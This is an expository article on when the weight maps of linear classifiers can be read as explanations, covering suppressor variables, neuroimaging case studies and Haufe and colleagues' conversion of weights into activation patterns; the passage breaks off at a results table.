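# Reading linear classifier weights as explanations: when a weight map can be trusted

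## What is a weight map, and what do people read from it?

A linear classifier sorts cases into two classes by multiplying each input number by a fixed weight, adding up the products and checking whether the total is positive or negative. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. The inputs, or features, can be the brightness of pixels in a photograph, the activity of voxels (the small cubes into which a brain scanner divides the head), the voltages at electrodes on the scalp or the frequencies of words in a document. Each feature has one weight, and pixels, voxels and electrodes have positions, so researchers can display their weights at those positions as an image, called a weight map.

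Researchers publish such maps, or ranked lists made from the same numbers, to explain what a classifier has found. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes the traditional habit of regarding linear models as easily explained "white boxes" and deeming a feature important when its weight is clearly different from zero. Whether that is right depends on what "important" means, because the word covers several claims, and some can be true of a feature while others are false.

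### The score and the picture

Write the features of one case as a list x = (x₁, …, xₚ) and the weights as a list w = (w₁, …, wₚ). The score of the case is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

where b is a constant, the bias. A positive score puts the case in one class and a negative score puts it in the other. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no decision, so the overall brightness of a weight map means nothing for the classification. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Geometrically, the cases with a score of zero form a flat boundary (a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three), and w points at right angles to it.

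For example, a classifier might have to tell a vertical bar from a horizontal one in a nine-pixel image, where a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark pixel as 0.

```
vertical bar      horizontal bar      weights

 0  1  0            0  0  0            0  +1   0
 0  1  0            1  1  1           −1   0  −1
 0  1  0            0  0  0            0  +1   0
```

With b = 0, the vertical bar scores +1 for its top pixel, 0 for its centre and +1 for its bottom pixel, for a total of +2. The horizontal bar scores −1, 0 and −1, for a total of −2. Few people would see a pattern in the weights written row by row as (0, +1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, +1, 0). On the grid, they form a positive vertical bar crossed by a negative horizontal one.

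The map is the vertical bar minus the horizontal bar, pixel by pixel, so it does not accurately show what either one looks like. The centre pixel is bright in both classes and the corners are dark in both, so these pixels cannot help to tell the classes apart and all have weight 0. A viewer who took the positive part of the map for a picture of the vertical class would wrongly conclude that vertical bars have a gap in the middle.

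### How training chooses the weights

Other weights would sort the two bars just as well. A weight of +2 on the top pixel and −2 on the left pixel, with zeros elsewhere, gives the same scores. The centre pixel could even have a weight of 5 if b were −5 to cancel it. The map therefore depends partly on how the training method selects among the possible sets of weights.

Linear discriminant analysis and linear support vector machines both use the form w·x + b (*Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers*, 2021), as does logistic regression. The methods differ in what they optimise. Logistic regression converts the score f into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and picks the weights that make the observed training labels as probable as possible. A support vector machine maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training cases, with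 a setting that controls how heavily margin violations are penalised. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction along which the averages of the two classes lie far apart while the spread within each class stays small (Treder, 2018, *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*).

Stating that last criterion precisely requires a few statistical terms. The mean of a feature is its average. Its variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations. It is positive if the features tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. In a collection of half vertical and half horizontal bars, the top pixel has a mean of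 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Its correlation is +1 with the bottom pixel and −1 with the left pixel. The centre pixel never varies, so its correlation with any other pixel is undefined.

Those figures pool the two classes. Discriminant analysis uses the covariance within classes, which measures each case's deviation from the mean of its own class. A table Σ, the covariance matrix, holds the variance of every feature on its diagonal and the covariance of every pair elsewhere. The weights are then

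w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the lists of feature means in the two classes. The bracket is the difference between the average images, which for the bars is exactly the map above. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts that difference for noise. If the features are uncorrelated within each class, the adjustment is plain division: each weight equals the feature's mean difference divided by its variance. A feature with a mean difference of 2 gets a weight of 2 if its variance is 1, and a weight of 0.5 if its variance is 4. Once features correlate, each weight also depends on the noise in the others, and a feature with no mean difference at all can get a large weight.

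Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this formula gives the best possible classifier when both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance. So a map can look odd even when the classifier was trained well.

Perfect bars don't vary within their classes, so Σ is all zeros and the formula fails. If every pixel also has independent noise of equal variance, the formula returns the bar map up to scale. A support vector machine trained on the noiseless bars returns the same map at half the size, with scores of +1 and −1. Logistic regression also returns it from those bars, at some other size, if a penalty stops the weights from growing without limit. The methods agree here because the example is simple, but their maps can differ when features are noisy and correlated.

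Discriminant analysis also has a close tie to ordinary regression. Label the classes +1 and −1 and choose the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between score and label. Treder shows that this least-squares fit gives the same w as the discriminant formula, up to scale, whatever the proportions of the two classes. The reason takes two lines. Let d be the difference between the class means and S the scatter within classes (Σ before averaging). Least squares works with the total scatter, which is S plus a term for the distance between the means, and its equation for w has the form

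(S + c·ddᵀ)w = k·d, and therefore Sw = (k − c·dᵀw)d

where c and k are numbers that depend only on the class sizes. The extra term affects the length of the right-hand side and leaves its direction alone, so w is still a multiple of S⁻¹d. For anyone reading maps, this means that the weights of a discriminant classifier are regression coefficients, with all the difficulties of interpretation that statisticians have long known in regression.

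In practice, training nearly always includes regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training criterion. Ridge penalises the squares of the weights, and lasso penalises their absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. As Haufe and colleagues explain, a model with many weights and little data can fit its training cases well and then fail on new ones, and the penalty guards against that. Treder notes that most brain imaging datasets have far more features than samples, so Σ has no inverse and the formula above gives no answer. Ridge replaces Σ with Σ + λI, which adds a constant λ to every variance and makes the matrix invertible. As λ increases, the map approaches a shrunken copy of the plain difference in means, so its appearance depends partly on the choice of λ.

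### Three readings of a weight

People draw at least three different conclusions from a large weight, one about the classifier, one about the data and one about the world.

The *model reading* is that the weight tells how the score changes if this feature alone changes. It is exactly true by construction. Raise feature i by an amount δ, hold everything else fixed, and every term of the sum except one cancels:

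f(x with xᵢ raised by δ) − f(x) = wᵢδ

Brightening the top pixel by half raises the score by 0.5. This holds without any assumption about noise, correlation or the quality of the training, even for a classifier that is wrong about everything. Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017) define the weights of linear models this way in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, as the expected change in output per unit increase in the input. Such an explanation is faithful to the model, meaning that it correctly describes how the classifier computes its output, regardless of what is true outside the classifier.

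The claim also has two limits. First, a feature may never change on its own in the data. Adding a bright top pixel to the horizontal bar raises its score from −2 to −1, but the result is a T-like shape that belongs to neither class. Second, in logistic regression, a given change in a feature always changes the score by the same amount, but the change in probability depends on the starting score. Raising the score by 1 takes the probability from 50% to 73% if the score was 0, and from 98.2% to 99.3% if it was 4.

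The *information reading* is that the feature carries information about the class, meaning that its values are distributed differently in the two classes, so someone who knew only this feature could guess the class better than chance. Most viewers of a brain map want to know this, but the weight does not measure it, because training fits all the weights jointly. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, gives an example that predicts wages from a 1985 survey of 534 workers. (It is a regression and has no classes, but the weights work in the same way.) A plot of wages against age alone shows higher pay for older workers, but the coefficient of age in the fitted model is negative. Both are correct, because the plot compares older workers with younger ones in general, while the coefficient compares those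 *who have the same education, experience and so on*.

Haufe and colleagues call it a "widespread misconception" that measurement channels with large weights are strongly related to the experimental condition. By their analysis, the weights directly show where the signal is only if the channels are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of real brain recordings. The word "information" is also ambiguous. *cc-Shapley* (2026) stresses that variables in combination can provide information that none of them provides alone, so anyone who calls a feature informative has to say whether they mean by itself or in combination with others.

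The *causal reading* is that changing the feature in the world would change the outcome. This is false for the bars, since painting over the top pixel of a vertical bar cuts its score from 2 to 1 but doesn't change the fact that the person drew a vertical bar. The mistake is easier to make with the wage data. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage and gives each year of education a coefficient of about 0.055, so each extra year raises the predicted wage by about 13%. That does not mean an extra year of school would raise a given person's pay by 13%. As scikit-learn's documentation notes, education may partly stand in for an unmeasured aptitude, because capable people may stay in school longer. A government that subsidised degrees because of the coefficient could therefore overestimate the benefit. Reading a weight as an effect requires two assumptions that the classifier's arithmetic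 cannot justify: that the influence runs from the feature to the outcome, and that no unmeasured common cause drives both.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon may remove tissue that has nothing to do with the function in question and miss tissue that does.

### How researchers use the maps

Published work often doesn't separate the three readings. In *Recognition of flight cadets brain functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Ye, Weng and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how flight training affects the brain. They analysed scans of 39 student pilots and 37 students on ground courses at the same university, taken at rest with their eyes closed. One set of features was the blood-oxygen signal in 116 brain regions at 250 time points, which gave 29,000 numbers per person. The researchers tested each feature for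 a difference between the groups and kept 40, from 21 regions. To make the map, they trained a support vector machine in five rounds, each on a different part of the data, then summed the absolute values of each feature's weights and averaged them. Nine regions had weights more than one standard deviation above the mean, and the researchers called these the "key brain regions".

The claim so far is that these features moved the classifier's score most per unit. The discussion then takes the concentration of key regions in the default mode network as an indication that the network's activity differs between pilots and other people, which is the information reading. The conclusion suggests that the pilots' networks were more active because of long-term training, which is the causal reading.

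Neither step follows from the weights. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the ranking cannot show whether any region was more or less active. The study had no scans from before the training, and the university had selected its flight cadets for fitness and eyesight, so a difference in visual regions could predate the training. The initial filter is also weak support. It used a significance level of 0.01, so 29,000 tests would pass about 290 features by chance even if the groups did not differ. The weights also came from a support vector machine, although logistic regression had classified these signals best, with an accuracy of 83.75%.

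The procedure is common. Rozovsky, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Gray Matter Differences in Adolescent Psychiatric Inpatients*, trained support vector machines on brain scans of adolescents with bipolar disorder, other diagnoses or none. For each comparison, they listed the 15 regions, out of 116, with the largest shares of the weight. They cite Haufe and colleagues in support of using weight maps to localise the discriminative features, although that paper is mainly a warning against doing so. The weight is also spread quite evenly across regions. In the comparison of full bipolar disorder with its milder, "other specified" form, the top region holds 3.06% of the weight, and all 15 together hold about 24%. The classifier drew on the whole brain, so a table of 15 regions makes the result look more local than it is. In 2026, *Optimal location for gesture decoding in the sensorimotor cortex*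 used a similar method for hand gestures. It averaged the absolute weights of 190 classifiers, one for each pair of 20 gestures, and projected the result onto the surface of the brain.

Keller, Sun and colleagues (2025) took more care in *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth*. They too mapped summed absolute values from support vector machines, but first converted the weights with a method from Haufe and colleagues that accounts for the covariance of the features. They also tested every location separately, without a classifier, and the two maps correlated at about 0.85. This agreement is evidence for the information reading, and Ye and colleagues' ranking lacks that kind of evidence.

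Text has no grid, so a text classifier's weight map is a list of words. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, trained linear classifiers on film reviews, news items and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. The features were TF-IDF values, which measure how often a word or two-word phrase occurs in a document and are reduced if it is common across the collection. For each document, Patil multiplied each word's value by its logistic regression coefficient for the predicted class. For example, a word with a value of 0.3 and a coefficient of 2 contributes 0.6 to the score. Patil treated words with positive products as supporting the prediction and words with negative products as contradicting it, and kept the top three, five or seven of each.

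Unlike bare weights, the list of these products describes an individual decision, because a word with a huge coefficient contributes nothing to a document in which it does not occur. The products add up to the score, apart from the constant, so they are as faithful to the model as the weights are, though how the total divides among the features depends on what counts as zero for each. Patil used the lists to check whether the explanations that a large language model, DeepSeek-R1, gave for its own answers mentioned the same words. That tells us about the language model only if the words that matter to the linear classifier also matter to the language model, which the coefficients cannot show. Patil accordingly calls the lists an external baseline and tested them by deleting words from the news items. The language model's accuracy was 85.4% after random deletions, 84.8% after the deletion of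 supporting words and 87.7% after the deletion of contradicting ones. Accuracy was only slightly lower for supporting words than for random deletion, so the gain from removing contradicting words is better evidence that the language model also responds to the listed words.

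## Why can a feature that carries no information get a large weight?

Suppose that one electrode picks up a brain signal s, which differs between two conditions, together with the patient's heartbeat d, which does not. A second electrode picks up only the heartbeat, so the two features are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. This is the simplest case that Haufe and colleagues use against weight maps. The best classifier takes the difference,

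x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

and its weights are therefore (1, −1). To put numbers on it, let the signal be +1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and let the heartbeat add +3 or −3.

| Signal (class) | Heartbeat | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The sign of x₁ follows the heartbeat and matches the class in only half of the rows. The values of x₂ are the same in both classes, so x₂ alone cannot predict the class. The difference between x₁ and x₂ gives the correct class in every row. The two electrodes look equally strong on the weight map, so a viewer would conclude that both carry information about the class, when only one does. According to Haufe and colleagues, nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal.

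The heartbeat is a distractor, a source of variation that several features share but that is unrelated to the class. The second electrode is a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the class by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

A suppressor can also be a measurement from a particular point in time. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes the brain's response to a stimulus from baseline activity, using measurements from before and after the stimulus. The change between the two measurements is informative, so both can get large weights. Someone reading the weights might then conclude that brain activity already differed between the classes before the stimulus.

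Wilming, Budding and colleagues give a medical example in their 2021 paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. If the normal level is 10 units higher in men, a good classifier subtracts 10 units from men's readings, which requires a weight on sex. A clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the general point that a model may use an attribute only to remove variation related to it from other, informative variables.

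### What the classifier gains

Perfect cancellation makes the heartbeat example look contrived. Haufe and colleagues' second example is more realistic, because both features have noise that cancels only in part. The class means are +1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and zero on x₂ in both classes. Within each class, the features follow a Gaussian distribution with this covariance matrix:

```
Σ =   1.02   −0.30
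     −0.30    0.15
```

The negative covariance means that x₂ tends to be low when noise pushes x₁ up. The discriminant formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) needs the determinant, which is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, and gives

w₁ = (0.15 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ 7.1

w₂ = (0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ 14.3

The feature that carries no information gets twice the weight of the feature that carries all of it.

The error rates show why. With x₁ alone, the best rule is to cut at zero. An error then requires noise of more than 1.5 in the wrong direction, which is 1.5/√1.02 ≈ 1.49 standard deviations, and that happens in 6.9% of cases. The score x₁ + 2x₂ has the same class means of ±1.5, because x₂ adds nothing on average, but the variance of its noise is

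1.02 + 4 × 0.15 + 4 × (−0.30) = 0.42

The class means now lie 2.31 standard deviations from the boundary, and the error rate is 1.0%. Adding the feature removes about 85% of the errors, even though it classifies no better than chance on its own.

For example, if a member of the negative class has noise of +2 in x₁, then x₁ = +0.5 and the classifier that uses x₁ alone misclassifies it. When the noise in x₁ is that high, x₂ averages about −0.6, so the combined score is about 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which is on the correct side.

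### The two-feature rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for any pair of features of which only x₁ is informative. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the noise in the two features and c the correlation between the noise in one and the noise in the other. Fix the weight of x₁ at 1 and call the weight of x₂ k. Since x₂ has the same mean in both classes, the score x₁ + kx₂ keeps the class means equally far apart whatever k is. The best k is therefore the one that minimises the variance of the noise in the score:

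s₁² + 2k·c·s₁s₂ + k²s₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

w₂/w₁ = k = −c·s₁/s₂

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, obtain the same ratio from the best possible classifier for Gaussian classes. In the example above, c is about −0.77, s₁ is 1.01 and s₂ is 0.39, so the ratio is 2, as before.

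The suppressor's weight is zero only if c is zero. Its sign is opposite to that of the noise correlation and is unrelated to the class, so it was negative in the heartbeat example and is positive here. The suppressor's weight is larger than the informative feature's whenever |c| is greater than s₂/s₁. This can only happen if the suppressor has the smaller standard deviation, because a small fluctuation must be multiplied by a large weight to cancel a bigger one. If the second electrode recorded the heartbeat at a tenth of its strength in the first, the best weights would be (1, −10), and the second electrode would dominate the map despite its weaker recording.

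The size of the weight also doesn't measure how much the suppressor helps. At the best k, the noise variance is s₁²(1 − c²), so the benefit depends on c alone, while the weight also depends on s₁/s₂. Take c = 0.1, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.05. The suppressor's weight is −2, twice the size of the other feature's weight, but the suppressor lowers the noise variance by only 1%. With class means at ±1.5, the error rate falls from 6.7% to 6.6%.

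An example from *cc-Shapley*, which uses it to criticise a different method of explanation, also follows the rule exactly. Patients take a blood glucose test for diabetes, but they have eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake has a standard deviation of 25 and is unrelated to diabetes. Breakfast and the other noise together give glucose a standard deviation of √(0.4² × 25² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 within each class, and its correlation with intake there is about 0.71. The weight of breakfast relative to glucose is then

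−0.71 × 14.1/25 ≈ −0.4

The negative weight on breakfast carbohydrate subtracts exactly the glucose that breakfast added. A glucose value of 125 is 40 above the healthy average for a patient who ate no carbohydrate, but it is average for a healthy patient who ate 100 units. Anyone who read the negative weight as information about diabetes would wrongly recommend a larger breakfast.

### Informative features with no weight or the wrong sign

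A map can also hide a feature that does carry information. Suppose that both features differ between the classes, by d₁ and d₂. The discriminant formula then gives, up to a positive factor,

w₂ ∝ d₂/s₂ − c·d₁/s₁

The first term is the feature's own signal relative to its noise, and the second corrects for the noise that the two features share. The map shows only the difference, so a viewer cannot tell how much of a weight is signal and how much is noise cancellation. Haufe and colleagues say that the weights of linear classifiers in general have to amplify the signal and suppress the noise at once, and that these two purposes cannot be separated in the weight of any one channel.

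The weight is zero if the second term equals the first, and its sign flips if the second term is larger. In the table, both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, and the mean differences are d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1. Used alone, x₁ has an error rate of 15.9% and x₂ has one of 30.9%, so x₂ is clearly informative, and its mean is higher in the positive class in every row.

| Noise correlation c | Weights, with w₁ set to 1 | Error rate with both features |
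|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (1, +0.8) | 6.3% |
| 0 | (1, +0.5) | 13.2% |
| +0.5 | (1, 0) | 15.9% |
| +0.8 | (1, −0.5) | 13.2% |

At c = 0.5, the weight of x₂ is zero because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known. The zero weight is useful for understanding the classifier, but it is a poor reason to tell a surgeon that the tissue under x₂ is unrelated to the task. At c = 0.8, the classifier is as accurate as at c = 0, and the weight of x₂ is just as large but negative. A viewer would take the negative weight as evidence that x₂ is lower in the positive class.

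The condition for a flipped sign has a counterpart in ordinary regression, which *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses to check for suppression. The weaker of two predictors is at risk if the correlation between them exceeds the weaker one's correlation with the outcome divided by the stronger one's. The correlation between them need not be high. In that study, the standard measure of overlap between predictors was 1.10, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. Few statisticians would worry about that much overlap, but a predictor would still be at risk if its correlation with the outcome were less than three tenths of the stronger one's.

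Crossing the threshold signals possible suppression but does not prove it, because the weaker predictor may have no relationship with the outcome for suppression to hide. The study therefore also fitted the predictor alone and compared its coefficient with the one from the joint model. For one language model, the coefficient of phrase frequency was credibly positive in both fits, so suppression was not needed to explain the positive sign.

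Regularisation can also remove an informative feature from the weight map. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) use pairs of voxels to show how weights can mislead. When only one voxel carries the signal and the noise in the two is independent, the weight map is right. If the noise is correlated instead, the voxel without signal gets a negative weight. When both voxels carry the same signal, lasso may arbitrarily keep one and give the other a weight of zero.

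If two voxels are identical, the score depends only on the sum of their weights. Lasso's penalty is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), because the absolute values add up to 1 each time, so small chance differences in the data can decide which voxel keeps a nonzero weight. Ridge penalizes the sum of squares, which is 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it spreads the weight evenly. (Near-duplicates also make weights unstable from one sample to the next, which is a separate problem.) Lasso doesn't protect against suppressors either, because a sparse classifier may still need one to predict as well as possible (Wilming et al., 2021).

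Testing each voxel on its own gives the right answer in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's correlated-noise case, because the test ignores the neighbour's noise. But it misses features that are informative only in combination with others.

### An idea from 1941

Statisticians and psychologists knew about this effect long before anyone trained a classifier on brain scans. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve its prediction, through its correlation with the other predictors. He called such a variable a "suppressor" because it suppresses the irrelevant variance in those predictors. For a psychologist building a battery of tests, this meant that a test that predicted nothing by itself could be worth including. The coefficients mislead only when someone reads them as describing how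 each variable relates to the outcome.

Later authors extended the term to more cases. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* distinguishes classical, negative and reciprocal suppression. *Classical* suppression is roughly Horst's case, in which the suppressor has little or no correlation with the outcome but correlates with another predictor. In *negative* suppression, a variable's weight has the opposite sign from its correlation with the outcome, as x₂ does in the table above when c is 0.8. *Reciprocal* suppression occurs when two predictors both correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other, so each cancels some of the other's noise. For example, two features with mean differences of 1, noise standard deviations of 1 and a noise correlation of −0.5 each get a weight of 1 when used alone and 2 when used together, and the error rate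 falls from 30.9% with one feature to 15.9% with both.

*cc-Shapley* argues that the classic papers partly contradict one another and that some of their definitions make sense only for linear models. It proposes a causal definition instead, in which a suppressor is any feature whose connection with the class runs through a collider, a variable that two others both affect. In the breakfast example, glucose is a collider because diabetes and breakfast both affect it. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, even though breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population as a whole. The causal definition covers nonlinear models and explains where the misleading association comes from. But it also includes features that are informative by themselves, and applying it requires knowing what causes what.

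Horst's narrow sense is the most useful for judging a weight map because it picks out clear mistakes. A map is wrong if it seems to locate the signal at a feature that, by itself, has no relationship with the class. When a feature has some relationship with the class but an odd weight, readers can disagree about what the map should have shown.

### How often does it matter?

Under the two-feature rule, any noise correlation gives the uninformative feature some weight. Real features nearly always share noise. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the noise in nearby voxels is highly correlated. Each scalp electrode records a mixture of many sources in the brain. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* suggests that background pixels in photographs could act as suppressors by recording the lighting. Suppressors must therefore be common, but it is still unclear whether their weights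 are large enough to mislead.

More data will not remove these large weights. In the worked example, the classifier would converge on the same ratio of 1 to 2 with unlimited data. Haufe and colleagues also simulated a grid of 64 channels with a distractor in a corner that had no signal. The weights in that corner were large, stayed stable across repeated simulations and would have passed a test of statistical significance. But the simulation was a hard case by design, with data made up of 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise.

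Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected on these grounds and tested a wider range of conditions. They started with five minutes of recordings from electrodes inside the skull of an epilepsy patient resting with eyes closed, and kept 38 channels after discarding the bad ones. They divided the recording into trials, labelled each trial A or B at random, and added a one-second artificial signal to some of the channels in the A trials. This gave them data with real noise and a signal whose location they knew exactly.

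They varied the strength of the signal from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average B trial, and the number of channels that contained it from 2 to all 38. For each combination, they trained a support vector machine and a sparser method, multiple kernel learning, which groups the features by channel. To rank the channels for the support vector machine, they averaged the absolute weights over time, much as Ye and colleagues did for brain regions. They counted a channel as a false positive if it ranked high but contained no signal.

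Both methods produced false positives only when the signal was weak, and multiple kernel learning produced fewer overall. In most conditions, a channel without signal was unlikely to reach the top ten. The support vector machine's channel map resembled the true signal fairly well, with an average similarity of 0.84 on a scale where 1 means an identical shape. For individual time points, the average similarity was only 0.66, so coarse maps were more reliable than fine ones. Testing each channel separately missed many active channels when the signal was weak and produced false positives when its strength was above 4. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that weights can "in some cases" be trusted as a proxy for the difference in neural signal.

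This is evidence that the worst case is not the typical one, but it doesn't carry over to every linear classifier. The two-feature rule depends only on c, s₁ and s₂, so in discriminant analysis a stronger signal doesn't change the ratio of the weights. A support vector machine, by contrast, maximizes the gap between the classes, and when the signal is large, cancelling all the noise leaves a narrower gap than cancelling part of it. In the heartbeat table, where the signal is ±1, a support vector machine gives the weights (1, −1). If the signal rises to ±15 while the heartbeat stays at ±3, the nearest cases from opposite classes are (12, −3) and (−12, 3). The weights are proportional to the difference between them, (24, −6), which is (1, −0.25) after rescaling. Discriminant analysis, with a tiny ridge penalty so that Σ has an inverse, gives practically (1, −1) both times. At least part of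 the reassuring result may therefore depend on the choice of classifier.

The ranking is also a lenient test that ignores the sign of a weight. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda estimate that typically only 2% to 20% of channels in real recordings of this kind respond selectively to a condition such as seeing faces, which is between one and eight channels out of 38. Reporting the ten highest-ranked channels from such a recording as the location of the signal would therefore include at least two false positives, however well the classifier had ranked them. False positives in the top ten were least likely when the signal was spread over many channels, a less realistic condition.

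Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say that many of their choices were arbitrary and that they did not vary how strongly the channels correlate with one another. By the two-feature rule, that correlation is what creates a suppressor. They expect brain scans to be spatially smoother than their recordings and suggest repeating the simulations with such data and with other classifiers. They also say it is not easy to tell which combination of signal strength and spread applies to a real dataset, and recommend comparing several measures, including separate tests of each channel and the accuracy of both sparse and non-sparse models. The combination can't be read from the weight map alone, because the same weights can come from a strong signal or from well-cancelled noise. Researchers need the covariance of the features to tell these two cases apart, and also to convert the weights into a map of the signal.

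## Can weights be converted into a map of where the signal is?

Multiplying the weights by the features' covariance matrix gives a map of how strongly each feature covaries with the score. Haufe and colleagues propose this conversion as the remedy for misleading weight maps and call the result an activation pattern. This pattern shows where the signal is if the score follows the signal closely.

The conversion turns a backward model into a forward model. A *backward model* calculates a hidden quantity, such as the class, from the measurements, and every classifier is a model of this kind. A *forward model* describes how the hidden quantity and the noise produced the measurements. In the heartbeat example, the forward model is

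x₁ = 1·s + d

x₂ = 0·s + d

The numbers in front of the signal s are (1, 0), which correctly place it at the first electrode. The backward model, s = x₁ − x₂, has the weights (1, −1). A surgeon needs the first pair to locate the signal, while a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs the second because it only has to extract the signal.

Researchers who know the classes can fit a forward model directly by regressing each feature on the class. Brain imaging researchers call this encoding, and they call training a classifier decoding. The theorem of Haufe and colleagues gives the corresponding forward model for a decoder that is already trained.

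### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that a model computes K scores from p features. An ordinary two-class classifier has K = 1. The two models are

backward: ŝ = Wᵀx

forward: x = Aŝ + ε

Here x is the list of features and ŝ the list of scores, both with their means subtracted. Each column of W holds the weights for one score, and the matching column of A holds that score's activation pattern. ε is the part of the features that the scores do not account for.

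The theorem has two conditions. The remainder must be uncorrelated with the scores, and no score may be a weighted sum of the others. Exactly one A then fits:

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σ_ŝ that of the scores. The proof needs only averages over cases, written E[ ]. Because the means are zero, E[xxᵀ] is Σₓ and E[ŝŝᵀ] is Σ_ŝ.

1. Multiply the forward model by ŝᵀ on the right and average: E[xŝᵀ] = AΣ_ŝ + E[εŝᵀ].
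2. The last term is zero by the first condition, so E[xŝᵀ] = AΣ_ŝ.
3. The backward model gives ŝᵀ = xᵀW, so E[xŝᵀ] is also E[xxᵀ]W = ΣₓW.
4. Therefore AΣ_ŝ = ΣₓW. The second condition guarantees that Σ_ŝ has an inverse, and multiplying by it gives the formula.

These steps show that no other A can work. This one works because, when ε is defined as x − Aŝ, the average of its product with the scores is ΣₓW − ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹Σ_ŝ, which is zero.

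The proof does not use the class, and it holds for a useless classifier as well as an excellent one because ε contains whatever the scores leave out. Haufe and colleagues therefore say that the correctness of a pattern depends entirely on how well the backward model isolated the signal.

With a single score, the formula becomes

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

The pattern entry for feature i is the slope of the line that best predicts that feature from the score. It is how much higher the feature is, on average, in cases whose score is higher by one, whereas a weight is how much the score rises when one feature rises by one and the others stay fixed. Dividing by the variance of the score scales all entries equally, so the covariances are enough for a single map. According to Haufe and colleagues, Parra and others had reached the same formula in 2005 by looking for the pattern that best reconstructs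 the data from the scores.

When several scores are correlated, the covariances also need to be multiplied by Σ_ŝ⁻¹. A feature that follows only the second score would also covary with the first, and this factor removes the overlap.

### What the conversion does to small examples

In the four rows of the heartbeat table, multiplying the first electrode's reading by the score x₁ − x₂ gives +4, −2, −2 and +4, which average 1. The second electrode's products are +3, −3, −3 and +3, which average 0. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), the same as in the forward model.

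In the two-feature example with Gaussian noise, the weights were proportional to (1, 2), although only x₁ carried information. Multiplying them by the covariance matrix gives

1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

so the pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). This uses the covariance within classes. The theorem uses the covariance of all cases together, which raises the first number to 2.67 if the classes are equally large and leaves the second at zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general rule: for discriminant analysis without regularisation, the conversion removes the influence of suppressors completely.

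The pattern also recovers informative features that a weight map hides. In the earlier table with mean differences of 2 and 1, the weight of x₂ went from +0.8 through zero to −0.5 as the noise correlation changed, but the pattern is proportional to (2, 1) in every row. For example, at a noise correlation of 0.8, the weights (1, −0.5) give the pattern (1 − 0.4, 0.8 − 0.5) = (0.6, 0.3).

Similarly, if lasso keeps one of two identical voxels and drops the other, both get the same pattern entry. Sparse weights can therefore correspond to a widespread signal. Haufe and colleagues add that, conversely, a model with nonzero weights on every channel may extract a signal that appears in only one.

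### Tests on simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on their simulated 8×8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs. The distractor overlapped it in the upper left and also appeared in the upper right. The signal's strength in each sample was the class label, +1 or −1, plus random noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, with a new noise covariance for each dataset, and trained logistic regression with no penalty, a lasso penalty or a ridge penalty. They then correlated each map with the signal's true pattern.

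| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
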